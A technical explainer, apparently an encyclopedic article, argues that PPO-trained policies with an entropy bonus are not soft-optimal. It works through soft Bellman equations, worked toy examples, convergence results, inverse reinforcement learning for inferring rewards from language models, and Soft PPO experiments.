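# Why PPO-trained policies are not soft-optimal: entropy bonuses, entropy collapse and clipping

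## What is a soft-optimal policy, and what does PPO optimize?

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and collecting numerical rewards. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO and its close variants now train large language models as well. In each situation, a PPO-trained system gives every available action a probability and draws one at random according to those probabilities, often even after training ends.

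In one body of theory, a learner maximizes reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. The best policy for this combined objective gives better actions higher probabilities by an exact rule, so anyone who knows the rule can calculate from the probabilities how much better one action is than another. A policy that follows the rule is *soft-optimal*. PPO-trained policies are not soft-optimal, even though PPO's objective often contains a bonus for unpredictability too. To see why, we need to write out both objectives in full.

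### States, actions and values

A delivery robot is at a junction with three doors. A customer behind door A pays 1, a customer behind door B pays 0.9, and door C leads to an empty yard, where the robot earns nothing. The junction is the *state* s, the choice of door is the *action* a, and the payment is the *reward* r. A *policy* π assigns a probability π(a|s) to every action in every state.

The robot's task ends after one door. In longer tasks, each action also moves the system to a new state, and actions are judged by the *return*, which is the sum of all rewards from now on. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the standard definitions based on the return. The *Q-value* Q(s,a) is the expected return after taking action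 a in state s and following the policy from then on. The state's value V(s) is the average of its Q-values under the policy, and the *advantage* of an action is Q(s,a) − V(s). If the robot picks each door a third of the time, the junction's value is 0.633, and the advantages are +0.367 for A, +0.267 for B and −0.633 for C. Q-values depend on how the system behaves later, so the literature reserves Q* for the optimal Q-values, which are calculated with the best possible behaviour after the first action.

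*Policy entropy* measures how spread out the action probabilities are in a state: H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), where log is the natural logarithm. It is zero when one action is certain. With three doors, its maximum is log 3 (about 1.10), reached when all three are equally likely.

### One decision

Suppose that the robot maximizes expected reward plus a weighted entropy term:

J(π) = Σ π(a) r(a) + τ H(π)

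The *temperature* τ is a positive number that sets how much reward one unit of entropy is worth. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, solve a slightly more general version of this problem with a short argument. Start from a guess at the answer,

π*(a) = exp(r(a)/τ) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(r(a)/τ)

Z is there only to make the probabilities sum to one, and a distribution of this form is a *softmax* of the rewards. Now measure how far an arbitrary policy π is from the guess with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when two distributions coincide:

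KL(π‖π*) = Σ π(a) [log π(a) − log π*(a)] = −H(π) − (1/τ) Σ π(a) r(a) + log Z

Multiplying by τ and rearranging gives

J(π) = τ log Z − τ KL(π‖π*)

The term τ log Z is the same for every policy, so J is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π = π*. As guessed, π* maximizes J, and it is the only policy that does.

It follows that the *log-odds* of two actions, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, equal the difference in their rewards divided by the temperature:

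log [π*(a)/π*(b)] = (r(a) − r(b)) / τ

For the three doors the numbers are these:

| | Reward | Probability at τ = 0.1 | Probability at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door A | 1 | 0.731 | 0.440 |
| Door B | 0.9 | 0.269 | 0.398 |
| Door C | 0 | 0.00003 | 0.162 |
| Entropy | | 0.58 | 1.02 |

At the lower temperature, the robot almost never enters the yard, but it still takes the slightly worse customer more than a quarter of the time. Doing so raises its score. Always choosing A would score exactly 1, while the softmax policy loses 0.027 in expected reward but gains 0.058 from entropy, for a total of 1.031. At τ = 1, entropy has so much weight that the robot visits the empty yard about one time in six.

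An observer who knows τ can recover the reward differences exactly. At τ = 0.1, the log-odds of A against B are 1, and multiplying by τ gives the true difference of 0.1. An observer who doesn't know τ can still recover the ratios between these differences, because at either temperature the log-odds of A against C are ten times those of A against B. Neither observer can recover the absolute rewards, because adding 5 to all three would not change any probability.

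Schulman, Chen and Abbeel replace the entropy with a penalty on the KL divergence from a *reference policy*, a fixed policy that the learner should stay close to. The solution is then the reference probability times exp(r(a)/τ), again divided by a normalizing constant. A uniform reference gives the entropy version again. With any other reference, an action can be likely because it has a high reward or because it was already likely under the reference, so an observer has to subtract the reference's log-odds before inferring rewards. This is important for language models because their reference is usually the model before reinforcement learning.

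### Many decisions

When one action leads to further decisions, the soft-optimal policy maximizes the discounted sum of reward plus τ times entropy over all present and future steps. The solution is again a softmax, but of quantities that look ahead. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, write it with the *soft Bellman equations*, which define the values of a state and of its actions in terms of the values one step later:

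Q_soft(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V_soft(s′)]

V_soft(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q_soft(s,a)/τ)

π(a|s) = exp( (Q_soft(s,a) − V_soft(s)) / τ )

Here s′ is the next state and E is the average over possible next states. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the optimal value of a state is its largest Q-value. The log-sum-exp in the second equation is a smoothed maximum. When there is more than one action, it is always greater than the largest Q-value, and the difference is larger when several actions are nearly as good as the best one. As τ goes to zero, the smoothing disappears and the ordinary equations return. Rewards and temperature enter only as a ratio, so very large rewards have the same effect as a very low temperature. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) recovers the ordinary problem by making the rewards very large.

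The entropy in these equations is *causal entropy*, which counts only the agent's own choices, each given what the agent knew when it made it, and leaves out chance events in the environment. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) shows that weighting each trajectory exponentially by its total reward fails when outcomes are uncertain. The resulting agent takes a risky shortcut because it might succeed, with too little regard for how likely that is.

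A *Boltzmann-rational* policy has a very similar formula, but it is a softmax of the ordinary optimal Q-values, π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q*(s,a)/τ), which don't include entropy. In a one-step problem it is identical to the soft-optimal policy, since both Q-values are just the reward. With more steps, the two policies generally differ because the soft-optimal policy's Q-values include entropy from later steps.

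Suppose door B now opens onto a hall with ten exits, all leading to the same customer and the same payment of 0.9. Doors A and C work as before, τ is 0.1, and there is no discounting. The optimal Q-values are still 1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0 for C, so a Boltzmann-rational robot still picks A 73% of the time, as in the table. The soft-optimal robot also values the entropy it can gain by choosing randomly among the ten exits, which adds τ log 10, or about 0.23, without losing any reward. This raises its soft Q-value for door B to 1.13, so it takes B 79% of the time and A only 21%.

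An observer who assumed those probabilities came from a Boltzmann-rational policy would conclude that B yields 0.13 more reward than A, when it actually yields 0.1 less. The soft-optimal policy's probabilities reflect its soft Q-values, which combine reward with future entropy. A policy that maximizes causal entropy may therefore take suboptimal actions with high probability, while a Boltzmann-rational policy never gives a worse action more probability than a better one. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses this difference to distinguish the two models.

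### What PPO maximizes

PPO is a policy-gradient method. Such methods run the current policy, estimate the advantage of each action taken, and adjust the policy's parameters (the weights of a neural network) to make actions with positive advantage more likely and those with negative advantage less likely. The simplest versions waste data by discarding each batch after one small step. Schulman and colleagues found that taking many steps on the same batch without a safeguard often led to destructively large updates, so PPO uses clipping as a safeguard.

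It works through the *probability ratio* ρ, which is the probability of the recorded action under the policy being updated divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. At the start of an update every ratio is 1. With Â for the estimated advantage, each recorded action contributes

min( ρ Â, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â )

to the objective. The function clip replaces a ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range, and a typical ε is 0.2. Say that the robot took door B when B's probability was 0.25. If the estimated advantage is positive, the term grows as the probability rises to 0.30 and is flat after that, so this sample gives no further push; this cut-off is the *upper clip*. If the advantage is negative, the push ends once the probability has fallen to 0.20, at the *lower clip*.

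Clipping removes the incentive to carry an improvement too far in one update, but taking the minimum keeps the incentive to reverse a move in the wrong direction. Suppose that door B turned out badly, yet updates driven by other samples have raised its probability to 0.40. The ratio is 1.6, and the minimum is the unclipped term, −1.6|Â|, because it is lower than the clipped term, −1.2|Â|. The gradient from this sample therefore still lowers the probability of B.

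Two more terms complete the objective, which for each recorded step is

L = min( ρ Â, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â ) − c₁ (V(s) − V_target)² + c₂ H(π(·|s))

The squared-error term trains a value function, which predicts the return from each state and can be a separate network or part of the policy's network. PPO uses these predictions to estimate advantages. The last term is the *entropy bonus*, with weight c₂. Programmers usually minimize the negative of L, which is why people call it PPO's "loss".

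One iteration of training runs as follows.

1. Several copies of the current policy act in parallel for a fixed number of steps, while the program records states, actions, rewards and the probability of each action taken.
2. The program estimates the advantages. For each step it computes the surprise δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), the amount by which the reward and the next state's value together beat the prediction. The advantage estimate is that surprise plus all later ones in the recorded segment, each weighted by a further factor of γλ, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1.
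3. The program divides the data into small batches and takes gradient steps on L, passing over the whole data set several times. Clipping does nothing at the first step, since all ratios are 1, and starts to bind as the policy moves away from its old self.
4. The updated policy takes the place of the old one and collects fresh data.

The case for clipping was empirical. Schulman and colleagues compared variants of the algorithm on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result on each task gets 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. The version with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39, mostly because it scored far below the random policy on one task.

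Schulman and colleagues presented the entropy bonus as an optional addition to ensure enough exploration, and they left it out of those robot experiments. They did not present it as a way to make probabilities encode values. Still, with c₂ in place of τ, the bonus looks much like the entropy term in the one-step problem, although it counts only the policy's entropy at the current state and does not add later entropy to the return.

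Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the PPO variant that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for language models, keeps the clipped ratio but drops the value function. It samples a group of answers to the same question and gives every token of an answer the same advantage. This advantage is the answer's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The original version also includes a penalty for KL divergence from a reference policy directly in the loss, though some later work, such as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), leaves it out.

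### Reading goals from behaviour

The distinction between these objectives matters in practice mainly when someone tries to infer a reward function from a policy's probabilities, as in *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for good behaviour, while IRL starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Researchers have used IRL to study animals and to teach robots by demonstration, and more recently to ask what objective a trained language model is in effect optimizing.

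Inferring a reward function from behaviour requires an assumption about how rewards produce behaviour, which Skalse and Abate call a behavioural model. They report that most current algorithms assume the agent is optimal, is Boltzmann-rational, or maximizes reward plus causal entropy. If the agent is assumed to be optimal, a single mistake in the data rules out the true reward function. Maximum causal entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart introduced, avoids this by treating the agent as soft-optimal. Every action has some positive probability, and mistakes that lose more expected reward are less likely.

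Gleave and Toyer describe the procedure as fitting a reward function by maximum likelihood. The algorithm starts with a candidate reward function, solves the soft Bellman equations to find its soft-optimal policy, and compares that policy with the demonstrations. If the demonstrator reached a feature more often than the policy does, the algorithm raises the reward for that feature. It repeats these steps until the policy and the demonstrations agree.

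Suppose that in the one-step version of the robot's task, an observer counts 1,000 visits to the junction, 731 through door A and 269 through door B. The log-odds of choosing door A are 1, so with τ = 0.1 the observer infers that customer A pays 0.1 more than customer B. The observer would infer the same difference for any agent with those frequencies, regardless of what produced them.

Even a correct behavioural model leaves some ambiguity. Belomestny and colleagues show that the rewards compatible with a given soft-optimal policy are exactly those of the form

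R(s,a) = τ log π(a|s) + f(s) − γ E[f(s′)]

where f can be almost any function of the state. The policy alone cannot settle which f is the right one. Skalse and Abate find this sort of ambiguity harmless as long as one uses the inferred reward in the environment it came from, with no such guarantee for new environments. A wrong behavioural model is a different kind of problem, and its consequences are uneven: the standard models tolerate some departures, but even a slightly wrong discount factor can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

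Recent attempts to audit language models rely on the same exponential link between reward and probability. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) trained a model with PPO to write less toxic text, then tried to recover the reward from its completions. They treated each prompt and its completion as a single decision. For each prompt, they paired a completion from the trained model with one from the original model, and modeled the probability of preferring the trained model's completion as a logistic function of the reward difference, which is a softmax over two options. They held the temperature fixed, so the size of the recovered reward depends partly on the temperature they chose. As a check, they retrained the original model on the inferred reward, and toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward.

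*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses the version with a reference policy. It assumes that a model trained on human feedback gives each response a probability proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty in training and corresponds to τ. The reward of a response is then β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, plus a constant for each prompt. Across the paper's test settings, the reconstructed rewards had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true ones. This is good evidence that the method can tell well-rewarded responses from badly rewarded ones, but weaker evidence about how large the differences are, because any positive multiple of the true reward would have the same correlation.

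## Does an entropy bonus make PPO's policy soft-optimal?

An entropy bonus does not make PPO's policy soft-optimal in most problems with more than one decision. The bonus rewards the policy for acting unpredictably in the states of the current batch. The soft-optimal policy also favours actions that lead to states where it can act unpredictably later, and nothing in PPO's objective rewards that.

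The literature often blurs this difference. *Deep Dive into Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Biological and Robotic Systems* (2024), a tutorial, links PPO's bonus to the principle of maximum entropy and calls the result "soft". *ReLU to the Rescue* (2023) credits Levine with showing that maximum-entropy policy gradients correspond exactly to the gradient estimator of A3C, an earlier algorithm with the same kind of bonus. They correspond only if the advantages include entropy from later steps, and A3C's advantages include only rewards.

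### The missing term

*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which introduced A3C, added entropy to the objective because it discouraged policies from settling too early on a suboptimal action. Take one recorded step, with action a in state s, and call the later states s₁, s₂ and so on. Let R be the return from this step on, and let ∇ stand for the derivative with respect to the policy's parameters. A3C then moves the parameters in the direction

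∇log π(a|s) × [R − V(s)] + τ ∇H(s)

The first part is the usual policy-gradient step, and the second makes the action probabilities in state s more even. PPO has the same two parts and also computes its advantages from rewards alone, as the full objective in *Beyond Softmax* (2025) shows. At the start of each update, when every probability ratio is 1, PPO's policy gradient has the same form as A3C's, with c₂ in place of τ.

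The gradient of the soft-optimal objective is

∇log π(a|s) × [R + τ(γH(s₁) + γ²H(s₂) + …) − V(s)] + τ ∇H(s)

where V(s) now predicts rewards and later entropy together. The additional term, τ(γH(s₁) + γ²H(s₂) + …), credits an action with the entropy of the states that follow it. With a one-step bonus, an action gets no such credit.

The product rule of calculus shows where the term comes from. Let d(s) be the expected discounted number of visits to state s. The total entropy that a policy collects is Σ d(s)H(s), and its gradient is

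Σ d(s) ∇H(s) + Σ H(s) ∇d(s)

A policy can raise its total entropy by making its action choices more random in the states it already visits, or by more often visiting states where its choices are already random. The gradient of the one-step bonus includes only the first effect. This is easy to miss in code, where the programmer adds the batch's average entropy to the objective and uses automatic differentiation. The states in the batch are fixed, so the resulting gradient reflects only how the parameters change the entropy H in those states. In PPO, the consequences of an action affect the policy update only through the advantages.

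Schulman, Chen and Abbeel say that the usual estimator is not a proper estimator of the return with entropy, because it ignores how actions affect entropy at later steps. They suggest thinking of departures from the reference policy as mental effort. The usual estimator counts the effort an action takes now but not the effort it will cause later. In *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017) make the same distinction between methods that greedily maximize entropy at the current step and methods that also aim for states with high entropy in the future. Only the second kind maximizes the entropy of whole trajectories.

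The corrected estimator of Schulman, Chen and Abbeel counts the current step's entropy twice only if an implementation adds the sampled quantity −log π(a|s) to the return. The average of ∇log π(a|s) × (−log π(a|s)) is already ∇H(s), so the separate term τ∇H(s) would repeat it. In *Residual Policy Gradient*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) object that the estimator double counts, but Schulman, Chen and Abbeel write the estimator with the entropy of the whole state, H(s). The current step's contribution is then the same for every action, so it cancels on average, and the separate term is still necessary.

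In language-model training, the penalty for leaving the reference policy often has the same omission. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) compares the gradient of a penalty on the whole answer, which weights each token by the sum of the log-ratios between policy and reference for that token and all later ones, with the gradient of a token-by-token penalty, which uses only the token's own log-ratio. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) calls the token-by-token version a partial gradient because it leaves out a token's effect on later tokens. One variance-reduced estimator gives a result that does not match even a partial gradient of any existing divergence between whole sequences. GRPO's original penalty is added directly to the loss, so it is one of the token-by-token versions. Beigi and colleagues assume an exponential link between reward and probability, which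 is the solution for the penalty on whole answers.

### Where the one-step bonus comes to rest

Suppose training with the one-step bonus reaches a *resting point*, a policy at which the average gradient is zero. *Combining policy gradient and Q-learning* (O'Donoghue, Munos and colleagues, 2016) derives the form of such a policy using Lagrange multipliers. The derivation is shorter for a tabular softmax policy, which stores one number θ(s,a) for every action in every state and sets π(a|s) = exp θ(s,a) / Σ_b exp θ(s,b). Changing the numbers for one state does not affect the policy in any other state.

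1. The reward part of the gradient with respect to θ(s,a) is d(s) π(a|s) [Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s)]. The superscript π marks the ordinary values of the current policy.
2. The entropy part is τ d(s) π(a|s) [−log π(a|s) − H(s)]. It is positive for actions that are less likely than is typical in that state and negative for the others.
3. At a resting point the two parts add up to zero. A softmax never gives an action zero probability, so if the policy visits the state at all, we can divide by d(s) π(a|s):

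Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s) − τ log π(a|s) − τ H(s) = 0

4. Solving for the probability gives

π(a|s) = exp( (Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s))/τ − H(s) )

V^π(s) and H(s) are the same for every action in a state, so π(a|s) is proportional to exp(Q^π(s,a)/τ).

This is a softmax with the right temperature, which probably explains some of the confusion. But the values inside it are the policy's ordinary Q-values. Repeating the four steps with entropy in the return puts a different quantity in their place:

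Q^π(s,a) + τ F^π(s,a)

where F^π(s,a) is the expected discounted entropy of all steps after this one. The condition for a resting point then turns into the soft Bellman equations, whose only solution is the soft-optimal policy.

For any given policy, the log-odds that the two conditions require differ by F^π(s,a) − F^π(s,b). The entropy weight τ doesn't appear in that expression, so making it small doesn't shrink the discrepancy. A small τ does give reward differences more influence on the log-odds, which hides the discrepancy when one action clearly earns more than the other, but not when they earn about the same.

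The policy in the one-step condition isn't Boltzmann-rational either, because Q^π takes the policy's own later mistakes into account and Q* does not.

The derivation assumes exact Q-values and separate parameters for each state. In a neural network, states share parameters, and O'Donoghue and colleagues note that the softmax formula is then unlikely to hold exactly. Instead, the log-probabilities are a locally best fit to the Q-values, something like a regression that gives the most weight to states the policy visits often. The one-step condition does not constrain the probabilities in states the policy never visits.

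Many PPO implementations also rescale the advantages. The version in *Beyond Softmax* normalizes them in each minibatch. This divides the advantages by their standard deviation σ but leaves the entropy bonus unchanged, so the temperature at a stationary point becomes c₂σ instead of c₂. With c₂ = 0.01 and σ = 0.4, the temperature is 0.004. Since σ changes from batch to batch, knowing c₂ isn't enough to determine the temperature, even in a problem with a single decision.

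### Left or Right

A small example shows the difference between the two objectives. From the start state, an agent can go Left or Right. Right gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Left gives no reward but leads to a second state with four actions, each of which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Without discounting, every route gives a total reward of 1, so any preference between Left and Right must come from entropy.

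In the second state, all four actions give the same reward, so their advantages are zero and only the one-step bonus affects the policy. It pushes each action's probability to a quarter. At the start, the Q-value of Left is 1 whatever the policy does in the second state, and the Q-value of Right is also 1. The log-odds therefore settle at (1 − 1)/τ = 0, and the agent goes Left half the time and Right half the time.

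For the soft-optimal policy, the four actions in the second state again get a quarter each. The soft value of that state is

τ log(4 exp(1/τ)) = 1 + τ log 4

This is the reward of 1 plus τ times the entropy of a free choice among four actions. The soft Q-value of Left is therefore 1 + τ log 4, and that of Right is 1, since no choices follow it. The log-odds of Left against Right are

(1 + τ log 4 − 1)/τ = log 4

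so Left is four times as likely as Right. The soft-optimal policy goes Left 80% of the time and Right 20%, and since τ has cancelled, it does so at every temperature.

The soft-optimal policy scores about 0.22τ higher than the 50/50 policy on the objective that counts all the entropy. Both policies earn a reward of 1, so the difference comes only from entropy. The problem has five equally good routes, and the soft-optimal policy takes each with probability one fifth (20% for Right, and 80% divided by four for the routes on the left). This is the most random way to choose among them, with a total entropy of log 5, or about 1.61. The 50/50 policy takes Right half the time and each route on the left one time in eight, for a total entropy of log 4, or about 1.39.

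Each policy changes when trained with the other's gradient. If the policy starts at 80/20, training with the one-step bonus moves it to 50/50, because both actions have an advantage of zero and the bonus raises the entropy in the start state. If the policy starts at 50/50 and the second state is already uniform, training with entropy in the return gives Left an advantage of about 0.69τ and Right about −0.69τ, so the probability of Left rises until it reaches 80%.

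The gap grows quickly with the number of later choices. If Left led to ten such choices in a row, with a reward of 1 only at the end, the soft-optimal odds would be 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one, while the one-step bonus would still give 50/50. A language model makes hundreds or thousands of token choices in an answer, and an early token can determine how much the later ones can vary. An observer who assumes the wrong one of these two policies will infer the wrong rewards.

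All three policies differ if the example is changed slightly, so that the second state has just two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0, Right gives a reward of 0.9, and τ is 0.5. Each policy then picks the better action in the second state 88% of the time, because no further choices follow. For the policy trained with the one-step bonus, Left is therefore worth 0.88, slightly less than Right. A Boltzmann-rational policy uses a value of 1 for Left, which assumes that the better action is always chosen later. The soft-optimal policy uses 1.06, which is 0.88 plus 0.18 for the entropy of the second choice.

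| Policy | Values in the softmax | Probability of Left when every route pays 1 | Probability of Left in the changed example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resting point of the one-step bonus | Q^π | 50% | 49% |
| Boltzmann-rational | Q* | 50% | 55% |
| Soft-optimal | Q_soft | 80% | 58% |

In the changed example, the one-step policy gives Right a slightly higher probability than Left, although an agent that acted perfectly would go Left. The policy's probabilities accurately reflect what will happen if the agent keeps acting as it does now, including its mistakes.

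### When the two agree

In problems with a single decision, there is no later entropy, so the one-step bonus gives the soft-optimal policy. The same holds for the last decision of any episode.

With more decisions, the two methods still agree if, in every state, all actions lead to the same expected discounted entropy afterwards. F^π then adds the same amount to each action's value, and the normalization removes it. For example, if Right also led to a state with four actions that each give a reward of 1, both methods would give 50/50. The methods would also agree in a game where every position offers the same number of equally good moves and every episode has the same length.

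Text generation hardly meets this condition. No entropy follows the token that ends an answer, while a lot may follow a token that opens another paragraph. A soft-optimal model would favour the longer continuation for that reason alone. A one-step bonus doesn't create this preference, although it does push the probabilities of stopping and continuing closer together.

### Does training reach these policies?

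Training with an entropy bonus may never reach a resting point. In *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017) say they know of no proof that A3C, which uses such a bonus, converges, and they believe that it doesn't.

Their argument starts by writing down what the algorithm tries to maximize in round k of training. In the notation used here, it is

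Σ d_k(s) Σ π(a|s) [A_k(s,a) − τ log π(a|s)]

where d_k and A_k are the state frequencies and advantages of the current policy. Neu and colleagues raise two concerns. The objective isn't convex in the variables that they consider natural, so the algorithm may stop early at a bad local optimum. And the objective changes from round to round, since a new policy brings new frequencies and new advantages. Gradient steps on a series of different objectives may never settle anywhere, and they regard this as the more serious problem. Trust region policy optimization, PPO's predecessor, avoids it by penalizing departures from the previous policy instead of low entropy. The successive objectives then add up to a sensible overall one, and Neu and colleagues show that the exact version of that algorithm converges to the policy with the highest reward.

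For a tabular policy, the concern about convexity looks weaker within a single round. With d_k and A_k held fixed, the problem at each state is the one-decision problem again, with advantages in place of rewards, and the softmax is its only maximum. The changing objective is still a difficulty, but Neu and colleagues don't prove that it prevents convergence. In their one experiment on the question, in a small grid world, training with the A3C-style objective earned about as much reward as training with a corrected objective that has a guarantee.

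They also point out that O'Donoghue and colleagues prove neither that a resting point exists nor that there is only one. In a finite problem with discounting, at least one exists by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, because the rule that takes a policy to the softmax of its Q-values is continuous. But there can be more than one. *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi and Littman, 2016) studies algorithms that estimate Q-values while acting on a softmax of those estimates. The estimates stop changing under exactly the condition that defines a resting point for the one-step bonus. The paper gives a problem with two states and two actions in which two different solutions coexist over a range of temperatures. At a temperature of about 0.06, one standard algorithm kept jumping between them. Policy gradients with the one-step bonus have the same two solutions in this problem,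 though they needn't jump between them.

An even simpler problem shows how this can happen. An agent can Stay, which pays 0.02 and returns it to the same state, or Quit, which pays nothing and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.98 and τ is 0.1. Always staying earns 0.02/(1 − 0.98) = 1. If the agent stays with probability p, the Q-value of Stay is 0.02/(1 − 0.98p), that of Quit is 0, and the condition for a resting point is

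log(p/(1 − p)) = 0.2/(1 − 0.98p)

The values of p that solve it are about 0.627, 0.952 and 0.99995. With small gradient steps, training ends at 0.627 if p starts below 0.952 and at 0.99995 if p starts above it. An agent that starts at 50/50 ends up staying 63% of the time, with an expected return of about 0.03 out of a possible 1. It keeps quitting because staying is worth little to an agent that will probably quit soon.

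With entropy in the return, the agent doesn't get stuck. At p = 0.627, the entropy of later choices raises the value of Stay from 0.05 to 0.22, which is enough to keep its probability rising. Training then continues to the soft-optimal policy, which chooses Stay about 99.995% of the time. Asadi and Littman's proposed replacement for their softmax average works for a related reason. It is the log-sum-exp from the soft Bellman equations minus a constant, and they prove that it always gives exactly one solution.

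The condition can have multiple solutions only if there is a loop. If an agent can never return to a state and every episode has a maximum length, there is exactly one solution, found by working backwards from the last decision. Text generation fits this case because every token makes the text longer. A tabular policy over texts would therefore have a single fixed point under the one-step bonus, but it still wouldn't be the soft-optimal policy.

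Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) prove in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that when entropy is included in the return, gradient steps on this objective lead to the soft-optimal policy. The shortfall in the objective shrinks at least as fast as e^(−Ct), where t is the number of steps and C is a positive constant. Without any entropy term, the shortfall in reward shrinks only in proportion to 1/t, and they prove that plain softmax policy gradients can't improve on that rate. The assumptions are strong: a tabular softmax policy, exact gradients, and a starting distribution that includes every state. Each action's gradient is proportional to its probability and would vanish if that probability went to zero, so they also have to rule this out. They show that with exact gradients the probabilities never fall below some positive floor.

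Sampling noise can break that floor. Ding, Zhang and Lavaei (2021), in *Beyond Exact Gradients*, give an example with two actions whose rewards are 2 and 1, at a temperature of 1. The soft-optimal policy takes the better action 73% of the time. When the policy is at 50/50, the gradient with respect to the log-odds of the better action is 0.25. If noisy updates have pushed those log-odds down to −10, the gradient is about 0.0005, and noise can easily exceed it. Their algorithm therefore uses large batches at first, to keep the policy out of regions where the gradient is this small, and small batches once it is near the solution. They prove that, with high probability, it comes within ε of the best achievable score using a number of samples that grows roughly as 1/ε².

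Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the number of samples this result requires also depends exponentially on other constants of the problem, and that without large batches there may be no guarantee unless the problem has some special structure. Neither theorem covers neural networks or clipping, so adding the missing entropy to PPO's return would give it the right objective but no proof that it reaches the soft-optimal policy.

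## What happens when PPO is changed to aim at soft optimality?

To aim PPO at the soft-optimal policy, one can add entropy to the reward before computing advantages. Researchers have tried this on simulated robots, and on Atari games with a related algorithm. It sometimes raises the reward the policy earns and sometimes makes little difference. But most of these experiments measure only reward, which is a poor guide to whether a policy is soft-optimal.

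### Soft PPO

Wang and colleagues call their version *Soft PPO*. It replaces the reward r(s,a) with

r(s,a) − τ log π(a|s)

and drops the separate entropy bonus. The new term pays extra for unlikely actions. At τ = 0.1, an action with probability 0.1 earns an extra 0.23, while one with probability 0.9 earns an extra 0.01. On average, the extra is τ times the state's entropy, so the advantages now include the later entropy that the one-step bonus leaves out.

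The experiments compared Soft PPO with three other versions of PPO on robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. One version has no entropy term, and another has the usual one-step bonus. The third adds −τ log π to the reward but also keeps the separate bonus, so it counts the current step's entropy twice. Each version was trained with five random seeds and evaluated over 500 episodes. The table gives the average return and its standard deviation.

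| | Ant | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 3919 ± 1033 | 2387 ± 1061 | 2255 ± 1189 |
| One-step bonus | 3888 ± 991 | 2696 ± 978 | 3292 ± 2006 |
| Doubled bonus | 3241 ± 1300 | 2612 ± 968 | −115 ± 73 |
| Soft PPO | 3846 ± 912 | 3105 ± 830 | 4994 ± 1262 |

Soft PPO has the highest average on two of the three robots, but the spread is large. On HalfCheetah, its average is about 1,700 higher than with the one-step bonus, which is only about 1.6 standard errors if most of the spread is between seeds. The best seed with the one-step bonus scored slightly higher than the best with Soft PPO (6049 against 5897). Wang and colleagues attribute the lower averages of the other versions mostly to more seeds getting stuck in poor local optima.

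The policy's design is a bigger problem for reading these results as a test of soft optimality. The policy draws the robots' torques from Gaussian distributions. The network computes the mean from the state, but all states share one standard deviation. Since a Gaussian's entropy depends only on its standard deviation, the policy has the same entropy in every state, and the total entropy after an action depends only on how long the episode lasts.

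In HalfCheetah, episodes normally run to a fixed time limit whatever the robot does. No action leads to more future entropy than any other, so with equal coefficients the one-step bonus and Soft PPO would have the same average gradient at the start of each update. Future entropy therefore can't explain the largest difference in the table.

The coefficients are a more likely explanation. On HalfCheetah, Wang and colleagues used about 0.135 for Soft PPO and 0.01 for the one-step bonus, which they acknowledge finer tuning could improve. The doubled bonus also used 0.135. With the same entropy in every state, it amounts to Soft PPO with at least twice the coefficient, and it failed completely. HalfCheetah seems very sensitive to the amount of entropy.

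Hopper's episodes can end early, so the entropy term rewards the robot for staying upright. But the coefficient is only 0.001, and in Ant it is even smaller. With a standard deviation of 1 in each of Hopper's three joints, the entropy term adds about 0.004 per step, compared with the environment's reward of 1 per step for staying alive.

Another way to put entropy in the return is to train a separate value function for it. *Entropy Regularizing Activation* (2025) describes a PPO variant that does this, Entropy Advantage Policy Optimisation (EAPO), which Choe and Kim introduced in 2024. One value function predicts future reward, the other predicts future entropy, and the algorithm combines them to guide the policy. *Entropy Regularizing Activation* proposes a different method, which constrains entropy through an activation function in the network. In the paper's own comparison on MuJoCo robots,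 this method did better than EAPO after 3 million training steps to EAPO's 4 million.

### Earlier tests of entropy in the return

Schulman, Chen and Abbeel had already compared the two kinds of bonus on Atari games in 2017, calling the one-step bonus "naive" and entropy in the return "proper". They used A2C, a version of A3C in which the parallel copies of the policy update together, with τ = 0.01, 320 million frames and three seeds. The proper version did as well as the naive one, or possibly better. The settings had been tuned for the naive version, so the comparison may understate the proper version's performance. In *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022) note that the comparison covered only six games and call it not very conclusive.

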